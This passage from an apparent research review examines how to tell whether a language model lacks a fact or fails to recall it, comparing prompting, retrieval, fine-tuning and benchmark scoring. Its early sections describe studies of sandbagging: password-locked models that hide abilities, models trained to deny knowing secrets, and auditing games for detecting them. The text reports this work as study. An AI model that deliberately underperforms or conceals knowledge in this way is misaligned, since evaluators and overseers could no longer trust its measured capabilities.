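The effect of prompting also varied a lot between models in a simpler test, in which Niyigaba and colleagues told ordinary models to underperform. Five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27% to 73%, but lowered that of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 24% to 16%. On school science questions, the examples lowered Mistral's score from 16.5% to 6.4%, apparently by making it better at avoiding right answers. A model that can't recall an answer would score around 25% by guessing, so scores far below that are a sign of withheld knowledge. If Mistral always picked one of four options, avoided the right one whenever it knew it, and guessed otherwise, then knowing a share f of the answers would give it a score of (1 − f) × 25%. Under those assumptions, a score of 6.4% implies that it knew about 74% of the answers.

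### Steering past the threshold

Le and colleagues found that the earlier steering had failed because of how it changed the internal state. In their password-locked models, the lock depended largely on the state's position along one direction in each layer. In one small Qwen model, the position was −28 when locked and +68 with the password. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero moves it only 29% of the way, which isn't enough. Adding a vector can also move it too little.

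Setting the position directly to its unlocked value in a few well-chosen layers recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability in the study's own eleven models. On three password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 94%, 99% and 44%. But the unlocked value came from running the models with the password, which a real tester wouldn't have. Without any use of the password, recovery was only about 28%. The higher figures are therefore better evidence of how the locks work than of what a tester could achieve.

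### Why code is harder than multiple choice

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so a prompt has to overcome the lock only once, and the model only has to recognise the right option. A program can be hundreds of tokens long, and the weak behaviour can return at any of them. If a prompt overcame the lock at each token with an independent probability of 0.99, and one bad token ruined the program, a 200-token program would succeed about 13% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, since a good opening makes a good continuation more likely, but a longer answer still gives the lock more chances to take effect. Fine-tuning avoids the problem because the model uses its changed weights at every token.

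Le and colleagues saw a similar difference with steering. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, steering seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability when they looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the recovery to 35%. In their own password-locked models, steering recovered 92% to 105% of the hidden coding ability in three models specialised for code, but only 39% in a general one. Those locks may have been easier to break than the one in *The Elicitation Game*.

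### When training recovers more than was hidden

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models were hiding an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability, and a second team was asked to identify those two. (Sandbagging means scoring below one's real ability on a test.) One of them, Cedar, had 70 billion parameters and imitated a model with 8 billion. The second team tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts, which helped Cedar less than they helped two models that hid nothing. Some of the prompts that raised scores were unrelated to the task. Neither a gain from prompting nor the lack of one therefore showed whether a model was hiding an ability.

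Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration brought both locked models up to at least their password scores on the tasks where they had been underperforming. The second locked model, Oak, underperformed only on computer security challenges. One demonstration raised its score on these by about 35 points, compared with 13 for the password. Removing the planted lock can't explain the other 22 points. They may reflect skill that ordinary prompts had missed, or something the model learned from the demonstration. Taylor and colleagues also kept whichever version from each training run scored highest on the test, which favours lucky results, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

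Models with no hidden abilities also improved, one of them by 10 points on difficult science questions. In tic-tac-toe, a demonstration could supply the answer because the opponent always played the same way. A model could win every game by copying the demonstrated moves, and most models reached nearly 100%.

Demonstrations from other tasks helped Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, but barely helped Oak on its one locked task. The transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found may therefore depend on the model having learned to underperform broadly.

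### Does planted hiding resemble a failure of recall?

In both a locked model and a model that can't recall a fact, the weights contain what the answer requires, but the usual prompt doesn't bring it out. In the Bayesian account of Genewein and colleagues, a password works like any other useful prompt, by shifting probability to a better source. But there are good reasons to doubt that the two kinds of model respond to the same methods.

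A lock acts like a single switch across subjects. Le and colleagues worked out steering directions from school science questions and used them to recover withheld knowledge of hazardous biology. Ordinary recall fails on some facts and succeeds on others within the same subject, so a single switch probably won't fix it. Even planted hiding varies, since the directions for models told to underperform differed almost completely from those for models fine-tuned to do so, and the first set did not work on the fine-tuned models.

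One demonstration can unlock a whole skill in a locked model, whereas supervised fine-tuning on thousands of ordinary questions often barely improves recall of other facts. Greenblatt and colleagues expected such a difference because a locked model's strong behaviour comes from recent training on the same task, so it may be unusually easy to bring back. They warn that their results are weaker evidence about accidental failures than about deliberate hiding.

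Multiple-choice questions add to the problem. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, models could often recognise facts they couldn't produce. A lock stops a model from giving even an answer it recognises, so high recovery on multiple-choice questions shows that a method can stop a model from withholding answers, but not that it can help a model recall them. A method that fails on locked models may still help with ordinary questions. For example, writing a background passage might improve recall without overcoming a lock.

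Two other experiments used facts instead of skills. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) taught models a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, and trained them to use it in their replies while denying that they knew it. The best methods had the model continue a ready-made opening, such as "My secret is:", or write the user's next message, and they worked better than tools for reading the network's internal state. But a model that uses a fact in reply after reply has already recalled it, so the experiment tests only whether a prompt can get the model to disclose it.

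Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, argue that models trained to conceal knowledge for an experiment may be a poor guide to concealment in other models. They tested Chinese models that developers had trained to censor political topics, asking 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answered truthfully, so they must have stored at least some of the facts. The most reliable methods for drawing out the truth were having the model continue a plain document instead of a chat, showing it 16 of its own truthful answers on other subjects, and fine-tuning it to be honest about unrelated matters. None of them removed all the false answers. This test is more realistic, but researchers can't tell how much of the models' knowledge each method missed, because the list of more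 than 1,500 correct facts came from another model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the censored models may never have learned some of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies are closer to a test of ordinary recall failure, because the models weren't trained to hide anything. Models trained on only one biography per person still failed most of the test questions, even after training on questions about other people. If a fact is stored in a form that questions can't retrieve, a few demonstrations may not bring it out.

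## Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning compared directly

When a model gives a wrong answer, a user can reword the question, supply documents or train the model further. The best method depends mostly on whether the fact is missing from the weights, stored but hard to recall, or easy to recall. No single experiment covers all three methods and all three cases, so this comparison combines studies that each cover part of it.

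### Facts the model never learned

Prompting alone can't supply a missing fact, but a model may still work out the answer. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about news from November 2025, which probably came after the models' training. Without search, the models declined to answer 43% to 77% of the questions. They got 69% to 79% of the rest right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some questions contained enough clues for an informed guess. Tests on new facts therefore need a baseline without retrieved documents or fine-tuning.

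*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of retrieval and training. According to *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025), Ovadia and colleagues found that retrieval worked better than continued training on plain text, and that training worked better when the training data included several paraphrases of the information.

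Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, ran a larger test with more than 10,000 four-option questions about events in 2024. They used three models of about 7 billion parameters whose training had ended before that year. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions from 200-token Wikipedia passages, and each question was meant to require combining several pieces of information. For retrieval, the system found 20 chunks, reranked them and put the best four in the prompt with three solved examples. The researchers also fine-tuned the models with LoRA in two ways. One continued ordinary text prediction on the event descriptions, and the other trained the model to choose the right option. The table gives accuracy in percent.

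| Model | No help | Training on the text | Retrieval | Training on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Training on questions beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points, but the test favoured training. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two questions about every passage. The models trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and were tested on GPT-4's, so they had already seen questions and answers about the same events. They may also have learned to recognise what correct options look like in machine-written questions. The same method raised scores on the QASC science questions from 34–46% to 78–87%, which suggests that learning how to choose among options can account for a large gain. Testing the models on events the training questions didn't cover would show how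 much they had learned about the task and how much about the events.

The weak result for training on the text may also be misleading. The event descriptions came in 1,000-token pieces that overlapped by 200 tokens, but the general training settings cut every sequence to 300 tokens. If that limit applied here, the models were trained on less than two fifths of the text.

Abonizio and colleagues studied a much smaller body of new text, 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, with four questions about each. They used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, whose training data ended in September 2022, and had another model grade its free-form answers. Training on the articles alone helped only modestly. They then added up to 40 rewritten versions of each article, some in simpler or denser language and some as questions and answers. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of versions and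 eventually came close to the score with retrieval, which was only a few points below the score when the model was given the correct article.

This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models recall facts much better after seeing them in several wordings. The question-and-answer versions helped most, but GPT-4o wrote both these and the test questions, so some of the training questions may have resembled the test questions. Without the question-and-answer versions, training came close only to a weaker form of retrieval, which gave the model five short chunks instead of a whole article. Llama 2's own paraphrases worked about as well as GPT-4o's, so a stronger model isn't always necessary to prepare the training text.

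Retrieval had an easy task here because there were only 117 articles to search. Adding retrieved news to unrelated questions from seven standard benchmarks also lowered the model's scores more than most kinds of training did. A system can avoid this drop by searching only when it needs to. Training slightly improved the benchmark scores at first, but they tended to fall as the amount of training text grew, and that loss persists because training changes the model's weights.

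### Text the model has already read

Retrieval can help a model even when it returns text the model was trained on, so a gain from retrieval doesn't prove that a fact was missing from the training data. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then had the models retrieve passages from either new text or the training text. For models with at least 728 million parameters, the training text produced 72% to 92% of the gain that new text produced, measured by the probability of the right answer.

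A model evidently doesn't retain all of its training data in a usable form. The experiment can't show whether the facts were absent from the weights or only hard to recall. It may also understate the value of new information, because both collections came from the same web crawl and probably shared many facts.

To describe the trade-off between memorising and retrieving, Singh and colleagues fitted this formula to the models' error on the right answers:

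loss = P(N, D) − C × (N / 10⁹)^(−δ) × (D / 10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR / 10⁹)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens available for retrieval. P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval, and the rest of the formula is the improvement from retrieval. C, δ, ζ and η are fitted separately for each benchmark. On Natural Questions, δ is about 0.6, so a model with a tenth as many parameters gains about four times as much from retrieval, if both models were trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

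Retrieval raised the probability of the right answer most in small models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions most in larger, better-trained models. Retrieval can make the right answer more probable and still leave a wrong answer more probable than it. A retrieval collection with one token of text per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed, and further text added little.

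Once a model had trained on about five tokens per parameter, adding one token to the retrieval collection reduced its loss as much as training on several more tokens. This comparison covers only the amount of text, not the computation that retrieval requires. The retriever used an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, more than twice the size of the largest language model in the study, and the language model also had to read the retrieved passages for every question.

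### Searching from memory

*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model's own memory could replace a search engine for facts that are stored but hard to recall. In this method, called self-search, the prompt tells the model to think, write a search query, and then write the search results itself. The model can repeat these steps any number of times before answering. Self-search is a form of generate-then-read in which the model also selects what to write about.

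Fan and colleagues then used GRPO to train models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Correct answers received a reward of 1 if they followed the required format and 0.9 if they didn't, while wrong answers received 0.1 if they followed it and 0 if they didn't. The training excluded the tokens of the search results that the model wrote itself, so it directly reinforced only the rest of the output. It could still change those results, because the same weights produce all of the output.

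The table shows exact-match scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over six question sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, and three more that require combining facts (MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle). All the trained versions started from the instruction-tuned model.

| Method | Trained for the task | Real search during the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | No | 21.7 |
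| Chain of thought | No | No | 25.0 |
| Retrieval | No | Yes | 39.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with ordinary thinking | Yes | No | 38.6 |
| ZeroSearch, trained with a model acting as a search engine | Yes | Yes | 41.5 |
| Self-search | Yes | No | 43.1 |

Most of the improvement came from training. The chain-of-thought baseline used the self-search prompt, so the prompt alone accounts for only about 3 of the 21 points between direct answers and trained self-search. On TriviaQA, the prompt lowered the score from 52.8% to 46.6%. Reinforcement learning without the search format reached 38.6%, so the format seems to have added about 4.5 points.

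The training probably didn't work mainly by teaching new facts. Scores rose by 15 to 19 points over the untrained prompt on the four question sets the researchers hadn't trained on, compared with about 16 and 25 points on the two they had. Better recall could explain these gains, but so could learning to phrase answers for exact-match scoring, as in Ma and Hewitt's experiments.

Trained self-search also beat retrieval, but the retrieval baseline had no training for the task and saw only three passages. Bamboogle, a benchmark with just 125 questions, accounted for about two thirds of the difference. Without it, self-search led by only about 1.5 points.

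Because the trained models already wrote search queries, Fan and colleagues could replace the invented results with real ones. The next table shows the average scores with prompting but no training, after self-search training, and after the same training with up to three real searches.

| Model | Untrained prompt | Trained self-search | With real search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.7 | 35.2 | 41.9 |
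| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 | 43.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.7 | 26.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4 | 30.2 | 47.9 |

Qwen2.5 7B gained almost 18 points from real search, which means many of the facts it needed were missing from its weights or still hard to recall after training. Llama 3.1 8B lost almost 8 points. Even a single real search lowered its scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where it had done well from memory, but raised them on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. Fan and colleagues suggest that Llama lost points because real search results differed too much from the ones it had learned to write. Whether search helps therefore depends on both what a model already knows and how well it uses the results.

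Another experiment trained models on the test questions, using each model's own most common answer to a question in place of the answer key. Llama 3.2 3B's average score rose from 35.2% to 56.1%, higher than Llama 3.1 8B's best score with the same method. This is surprising because choosing the most common answer barely helped before training. If other researchers can reproduce the result, it would suggest that small models can state far more than ordinary training brings out.

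### A thousand attempts at the same question

Fan and colleagues also sampled up to 1,024 answers per question from untrained models with the self-search prompt. Averaged over the six sets, pass@k rose from 25.5% with one sample to 67.8% with 1,024 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35.2% to 70.5% for the 70B version. On TriviaQA, the two models scored almost the same with 1,024 samples, at 81.2% and 81.4%.

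The small model doesn't necessarily store almost as much as the large one, because so many attempts also produce lucky guesses. Fan and colleagues describe the results with the formula

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where c is pass@k, and a and b are both negative. As k grows, k^b approaches zero and c approaches 100%. The formula therefore predicts that any model will eventually answer every question, so it can't be used to estimate how much a model has stored. For all nine models with detailed results, the measured score at 1,024 samples was 1 to 3 points below the curve, which suggests that the real gains were already slowing down faster than the formula predicts.

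The models usually couldn't turn these correct answers into better final answers. Taking the most common answer helped only slightly, even with many samples. When Fan and colleagues kept the number of thinking tokens equal, thinking longer worked no better than generating more short attempts. The same was true of writing search results in separate steps, and of adding "Wait, wait, wait" after an answer to make the model reconsider, when the total number of tokens was equal.

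These results are compatible with the gains from thinking reported in *Thinking to Recall*. Gekhman and colleagues compared the same number of answers with and without thinking, while Fan and colleagues let the model use the tokens it saved by not thinking to make more attempts. A user who wants one answer can benefit from thinking even if many short attempts would contain the right answer more often.

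The same problem affects a comparison on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. GPT-4o with search scored 1.9%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored about 10%. With enough samples, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B exceeded o1's score without search. But the Llama and Qwen scores were pass@k, while the OpenAI models got one attempt, and picking out the correct sample would usually require searching the web.

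Models with search have since become much better. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 turns of search. Small models' scores with many samples are therefore no longer close to those of the best search systems.

But high scores on BrowseComp don't necessarily come from good searching. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study by researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions and Kimi K2.6 answered 25.5%. Some of these answers may come from real knowledge of the subjects, but the benchmark's answers may also have been in the models' training data. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s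 BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers have leaked onto the web through papers, blog posts and software forums, where a model can also find them during the test.

### When models choose to search

A user usually can't tell which facts a model has stored, so many products let the model decide when to search. One way to decide is to measure the model's uncertainty. Fan and colleagues tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Their system always searched for the first query, then used the web again only if entropy rose while the model was writing that query. This cut the number of searches by 20% to 42%. Three of the four models scored about the same or better, but Qwen2.5 7B, which had gained most from search, lost more than 3 points.

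Commercial models can also adapt their searching to the question, though they don't always search when it could help. Pathirage and Srijomkwan gave their five models access to search and added 200 easy questions, which the models answered from memory with at least 98.5% accuracy. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for only 1% of the easy questions but for 90% to 92% of those about recent news, where they reached 83% accuracy. Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions. It answered 38 of those 39 correctly but chose "not enough information" for most of the others.

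The wording of the question strongly affected whether the models searched. About 58% of the news questions contained a clue such as "recent" or a year, while almost none of the easy questions did. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with such a clue and 82% of those without one. For Mistral Small, the figures were 34% and 2%. Some of the models' apparent awareness of missing knowledge is therefore a response to words that suggest a recent event. The instructions also differed between models. Most were told to search only for current or obscure information, but GPT-5 mini did not receive this instruction because of a programming error. The search records for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku were too unreliable to compare.

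*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested models on harder questions. The latest version reports tests from August 2026 and includes 783 questions about facts from before the models' training ended and 288 questions whose answers changed afterwards. The models could search up to twice per question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, search available | Changed facts, search available |
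|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 66.2 |

Search raised scores on the older facts by 14 to 33 points, even though those facts could have been in the training data. As in the retrieval experiments by Singh and colleagues, search can help whether such a fact is missing or only hard to recall.

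Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for about 87% of the questions about older facts. When Kale turned search off, the model answered only 36% of those questions correctly, compared with about 79% of the questions it had chosen not to search for. It was therefore more likely to search when it could not recall the answer. GPT-5 mini searched for about 78% of the older-fact questions, but for 1% of the easy questions in the other study. Kale's questions were harder, and all of them mentioned a time, so either difference could explain the extra searches.

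Search also carried a risk for facts that a model could already state. On the questions where Haiku searched, it corrected 295 wrong answers but replaced 33 right ones with wrong ones, about 14% of those it had got right from memory. These changed answers are better evidence of harm than Kale's other finding, that accuracy was highest when models didn't search and fell as they made more searches. Kale takes that pattern as evidence that unnecessary searches can do harm, but models tend to search more when a question is hard, which would produce the same pattern even if every search helped.

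The study of BrowseComp described in The Decoder tested this risk more directly. The researchers kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the right answers. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% without tools to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. When a search finds no support, a model may abandon an answer it had correctly recalled. A model can also make the opposite mistake and search only for support for its first guess. More than half of the search queries came from the models' own reasoning instead of earlier search results, and when the models found relevant evidence, they used it less than a third of the time.

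The models in Kale's tests searched for 88% to 94% of the questions about facts that had changed since training, but their accuracy was only 61% to 71%, mostly because of poor queries or poor sources. Accuracy was 85% to 91% with a simple method that always searched Google, had the model summarise the titles and snippets of the top two results, and then asked it to answer from the summary. The questions suited this method particularly well, because Kale had chosen ones that a standard search could answer in its first one or two results. Even so, always searching can work better than letting the model decide when the answer is known to be recent.

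### Choosing a method

A single web search costs little. Kale used services that charged $10 per 1,000 searches, or about one cent per question, plus the cost of reading the results. Training costs more at the start but can make later answers cheaper if the model no longer needs to search. Self-search training used eight Nvidia A800 chips, and the model still had to write its own search results for every answer.

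| State of the fact | What usually works | Main costs and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the weights | Retrieval, especially if the fact may change. Training can also work if the model sees many rewordings or questions about the same text. | Retrieval needs a searchable collection or paid searches, and more text to read each time. Training needs extra text and computation, and can damage other knowledge. |
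| Stored but hard to recall | Thinking or writing a passage first, at little cost. Reinforcement learning often recovers more, and retrieval can help without any training. | Thinking and written passages add tokens to every answer. Reinforcement learning needs questions with known answers and many sampled attempts. |
| Easy to recall | A direct question. | Almost no extra cost. Unnecessary searches add expense and can replace a right answer with a wrong one. |

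## What a test score says about what a model knows

A single test score can't show which wrong answers come from missing facts and which from failed recall. Suppose a tester asks a model one question about each of 1,000 facts. The model answers 620 correctly when asked directly, with default settings and no tools. It answers 800 correctly with thinking turned on and the best prompt the tester could find. When given the source text that leads up to each fact, it supplies 940 of the facts. With a search tool, it answers 970 questions correctly.

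The first number is the default closed-book score. The second is the best closed-book score found so far, and it rises whenever someone finds a better prompt. The third is an estimate of how much the model has stored, in the behavioural sense that Calderon and colleagues use. The fourth is the score of the model and the search engine together, so it doesn't measure what is in the weights.

Assume for now that each larger group of facts contains the smaller ones. By default, the model failed 380 questions, which split as follows:

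| Facts the model failed to state by default | Number | Share of the failures | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with thinking and a better prompt | 180 | 47% | Change the default settings |
| Stated only with the source text in view | 140 | 37% | Train the model to recall them, or use retrieval |
| Never stated without search | 60 | 16% | Add training data, or use retrieval |

Someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the model lacks 38% of the facts, when it lacks about 6%.

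The most relevant score for a user is the one for the set-up they will use, which is 970 for a chatbot that searches the web and 620 for a model run offline with default settings. A developer learns most from the differences between scores, since each calls for a different fix. A safety evaluator wants to know what a determined person could get out of the model. For that purpose, 800 is a minimum, and 940 is a better guide to what later prompts or further training might reach. The evaluator should also compare the 970 with the number of answers a person could find using the search engine alone. If that number is 960, the model adds little as a source of facts.

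In practice, the larger groups don't contain every fact in the smaller ones. Thinking might correct 210 wrong answers and spoil 30 right ones, which gives the same net gain of 180. The model could then state 830 of the facts in at least one of the two modes. Search might supply 50 of the 60 missing facts but cause the model to get 20 stored facts wrong, which also gives 970. A tester can see this only by recording the result for every question, not just the totals.

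The estimate of 940 could be too high or too low. If the model could use the source text to infer a fifth of the facts it hadn't stored, it would have stored only 925 and inferred 15 of the other 75. It might also have stored some facts that this text didn't bring out.

### Published scores with missing settings

Readers of a published score need to know which of these numbers it is, but most studies leave out the details needed to tell. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched the research database OpenAlex for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 records, 18,574 were studies that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Most were in medicine or covered several fields, and the rest were in law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

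Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to fill in a form for each study from its title and abstract. They could also retrieve machine-readable full texts for 4,766 studies, which the model searched for the test settings. The table shows how often the full texts reported each setting, counting only studies to which it applied.

| Setting | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
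| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether thinking was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

The last figure rose from 0.6% for studies published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from early 2026. Abstracts were much worse than full texts. Only 2.2% of abstracts about models with a thinking mode mentioned whether it was on.

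A study can count as reporting its prompting strategy if it says only that the prompt contained no solved examples. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a smaller audit by Ko and colleagues (2025) of 159 medical studies in leading journals. Of these, 49.1% gave the exact prompt, 96.9% gave the model version and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access. Studies in less selective journals probably give the model version less often. In their own larger audit, Gringras and Salahshoor classified 995 studies from 2025 and early 2026 as using GPT-3.5 or an older model as their strongest. Only 207 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others just wrote "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5.

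Even a study that names the model and mentions thinking may leave out the effort setting, which can affect scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its Intelligence Index at low thinking effort and 58 at maximum effort. The index combines nine tests, mostly of coding, science and office work, so recall of facts may depend less on effort. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy on the company's test of factual knowledge differed by only one point between the two highest effort settings.

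The audit has full texts for only about a quarter of its studies, and studies whose full text a program can download may differ from the rest. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their keyword search caught about 60% of the eligible studies in the two subject areas they checked. They coded a sample of abstracts by hand to check the language model, but they were the only two coders, and another language model settled their disagreements.

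A study that doesn't report its settings may still have used good ones. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any tests, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change with better prompts or newer models. They illustrate the possible effect with a coding benchmark on which nine successive downgrades reduce a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. This is a poor estimate because only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those three also changed the model.

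The audit does establish that readers usually can't tell what a score measures. The conclusions they read are also often broader than the test. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, although each study had tested particular models with particular settings.

### Willingness to guess

Two models that can recall the same facts can get different scores if one guesses more. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that giving credit for right answers without penalising wrong ones encourages models to attempt every question. Its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, therefore scores a wrong answer below no answer (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

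Their main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it changes the expected number of points by

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is positive only when p is above 0.5. Under plain accuracy, a guess with a 10% chance is worth making. Under this score, it loses 0.8 points on average. But a model that plays by this rule would also keep back an answer with a 40% chance of being right, and a 40% chance on an obscure question usually means that the model has stored something relevant.

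The current version of the test, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, has 3,000 private questions with open answers. Each model answers them once without tools, so the results are closed-book scores at whatever thinking effort the tester selects.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

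hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong, and skips none, has a rate of 100%. A model that gets 10 right and 45 wrong, and skips 45, has a rate of 50%, although it makes more than four times as many errors.

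The next table breaks down results from late October 2026. Every column except the last gives a percentage of all questions. The figures for wrong and remaining answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.1 are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
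|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 |

Fable had the highest accuracy of these models and also the most wrong answers. Carbon had the best score after the penalty. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a score of 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5.

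Opus's higher accuracy doesn't prove that it stored more of these facts than Carbon. Carbon left 37% of the questions open or incomplete, and it would have matched Opus's accuracy if it had answered them and got about one in five right. That is plausible, since about a third of the additional answers were right when thinking led an earlier Gemini model to attempt more SimpleQA questions. The published scores can't show whether Carbon would reach that rate, but a tester could find out by asking Carbon those questions again and requiring an answer.

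The November figures also show that a model can be accurate without being cautious. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 59%, more than five times Carbon's. This means that when Astra didn't give a right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%.

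A developer can change this habit a lot between models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and accuracy did not fall. If most of the older model's guesses were wrong, dropping them would have lowered accuracy only slightly. The newer model may also have known more, which would have made up for any lucky guesses it no longer made.

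A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much either. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, no matter how much it knew. In another set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, though its name suggests it has only about a billion parameters.

### Scores that are too high

Most of the errors described so far make a model seem to know less than it does, but searching for better prompts can make it seem to know more. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 200 questions, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 62%. Each score has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so if the scores were independent, the best of the 20 would average about 68%. The inflation is smaller when all the prompts use the same questions, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together. Scoring the chosen prompt on fresh questions removes this inflation.

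A prompt can score well on new questions without drawing out what the model knows if those questions share a pattern with the ones used to find the prompt. For example, if "French" is the right answer to 40% of the questions about native languages in both sets, a prompt that makes the model always answer "French" scores 40% on both. Zhong and colleagues warned in 2021 that the questions used to train prompts to draw facts out of BERT contained such patterns, and that the trained prompts could exploit them. To check for this, a tester can compare a prompt's score with the score from always giving the most common answer.

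Test questions can also get into the training data. Balloccu and colleagues (2024), cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, audited 255 studies of ChatGPT and found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark items to the models within roughly a year. The company may not have trained on those items, but those researchers could no longer rule it out.

A model that learned an answer from a leaked test has that fact in its weights, but its score no longer represents how much it knows of the facts the test was meant to sample. If 200 of 1,000 questions have leaked, and the model gets 95% of those right and 50% of the others, it scores 59%, but it would score 50% on similar questions that haven't leaked.

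Keeping questions private reduces the risk of leakage. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed from AA-Omniscience the questions it had already made public and those that had become too easy, and published a new set of examples. The scores of 86 models on the public and private questions were almost identical, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This provides a baseline for detecting leaks. If models later do better on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage will be the likely reason. The similar scores don't show that nothing will leak, because the company had selected the public examples to match the private ones.

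Multiple-choice tests have a further weakness, which is that a model can find the right option by ruling out the others. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two of the three wrong options in every other question. It then gets half of the remaining 60% right by guessing, for a total of 70%. The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model without the answer has a 25% chance:

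share known = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

So even the corrected figure is 20 points too high. The model uses a kind of knowledge to rule out the options, but that knowledge isn't the fact the question asks for.

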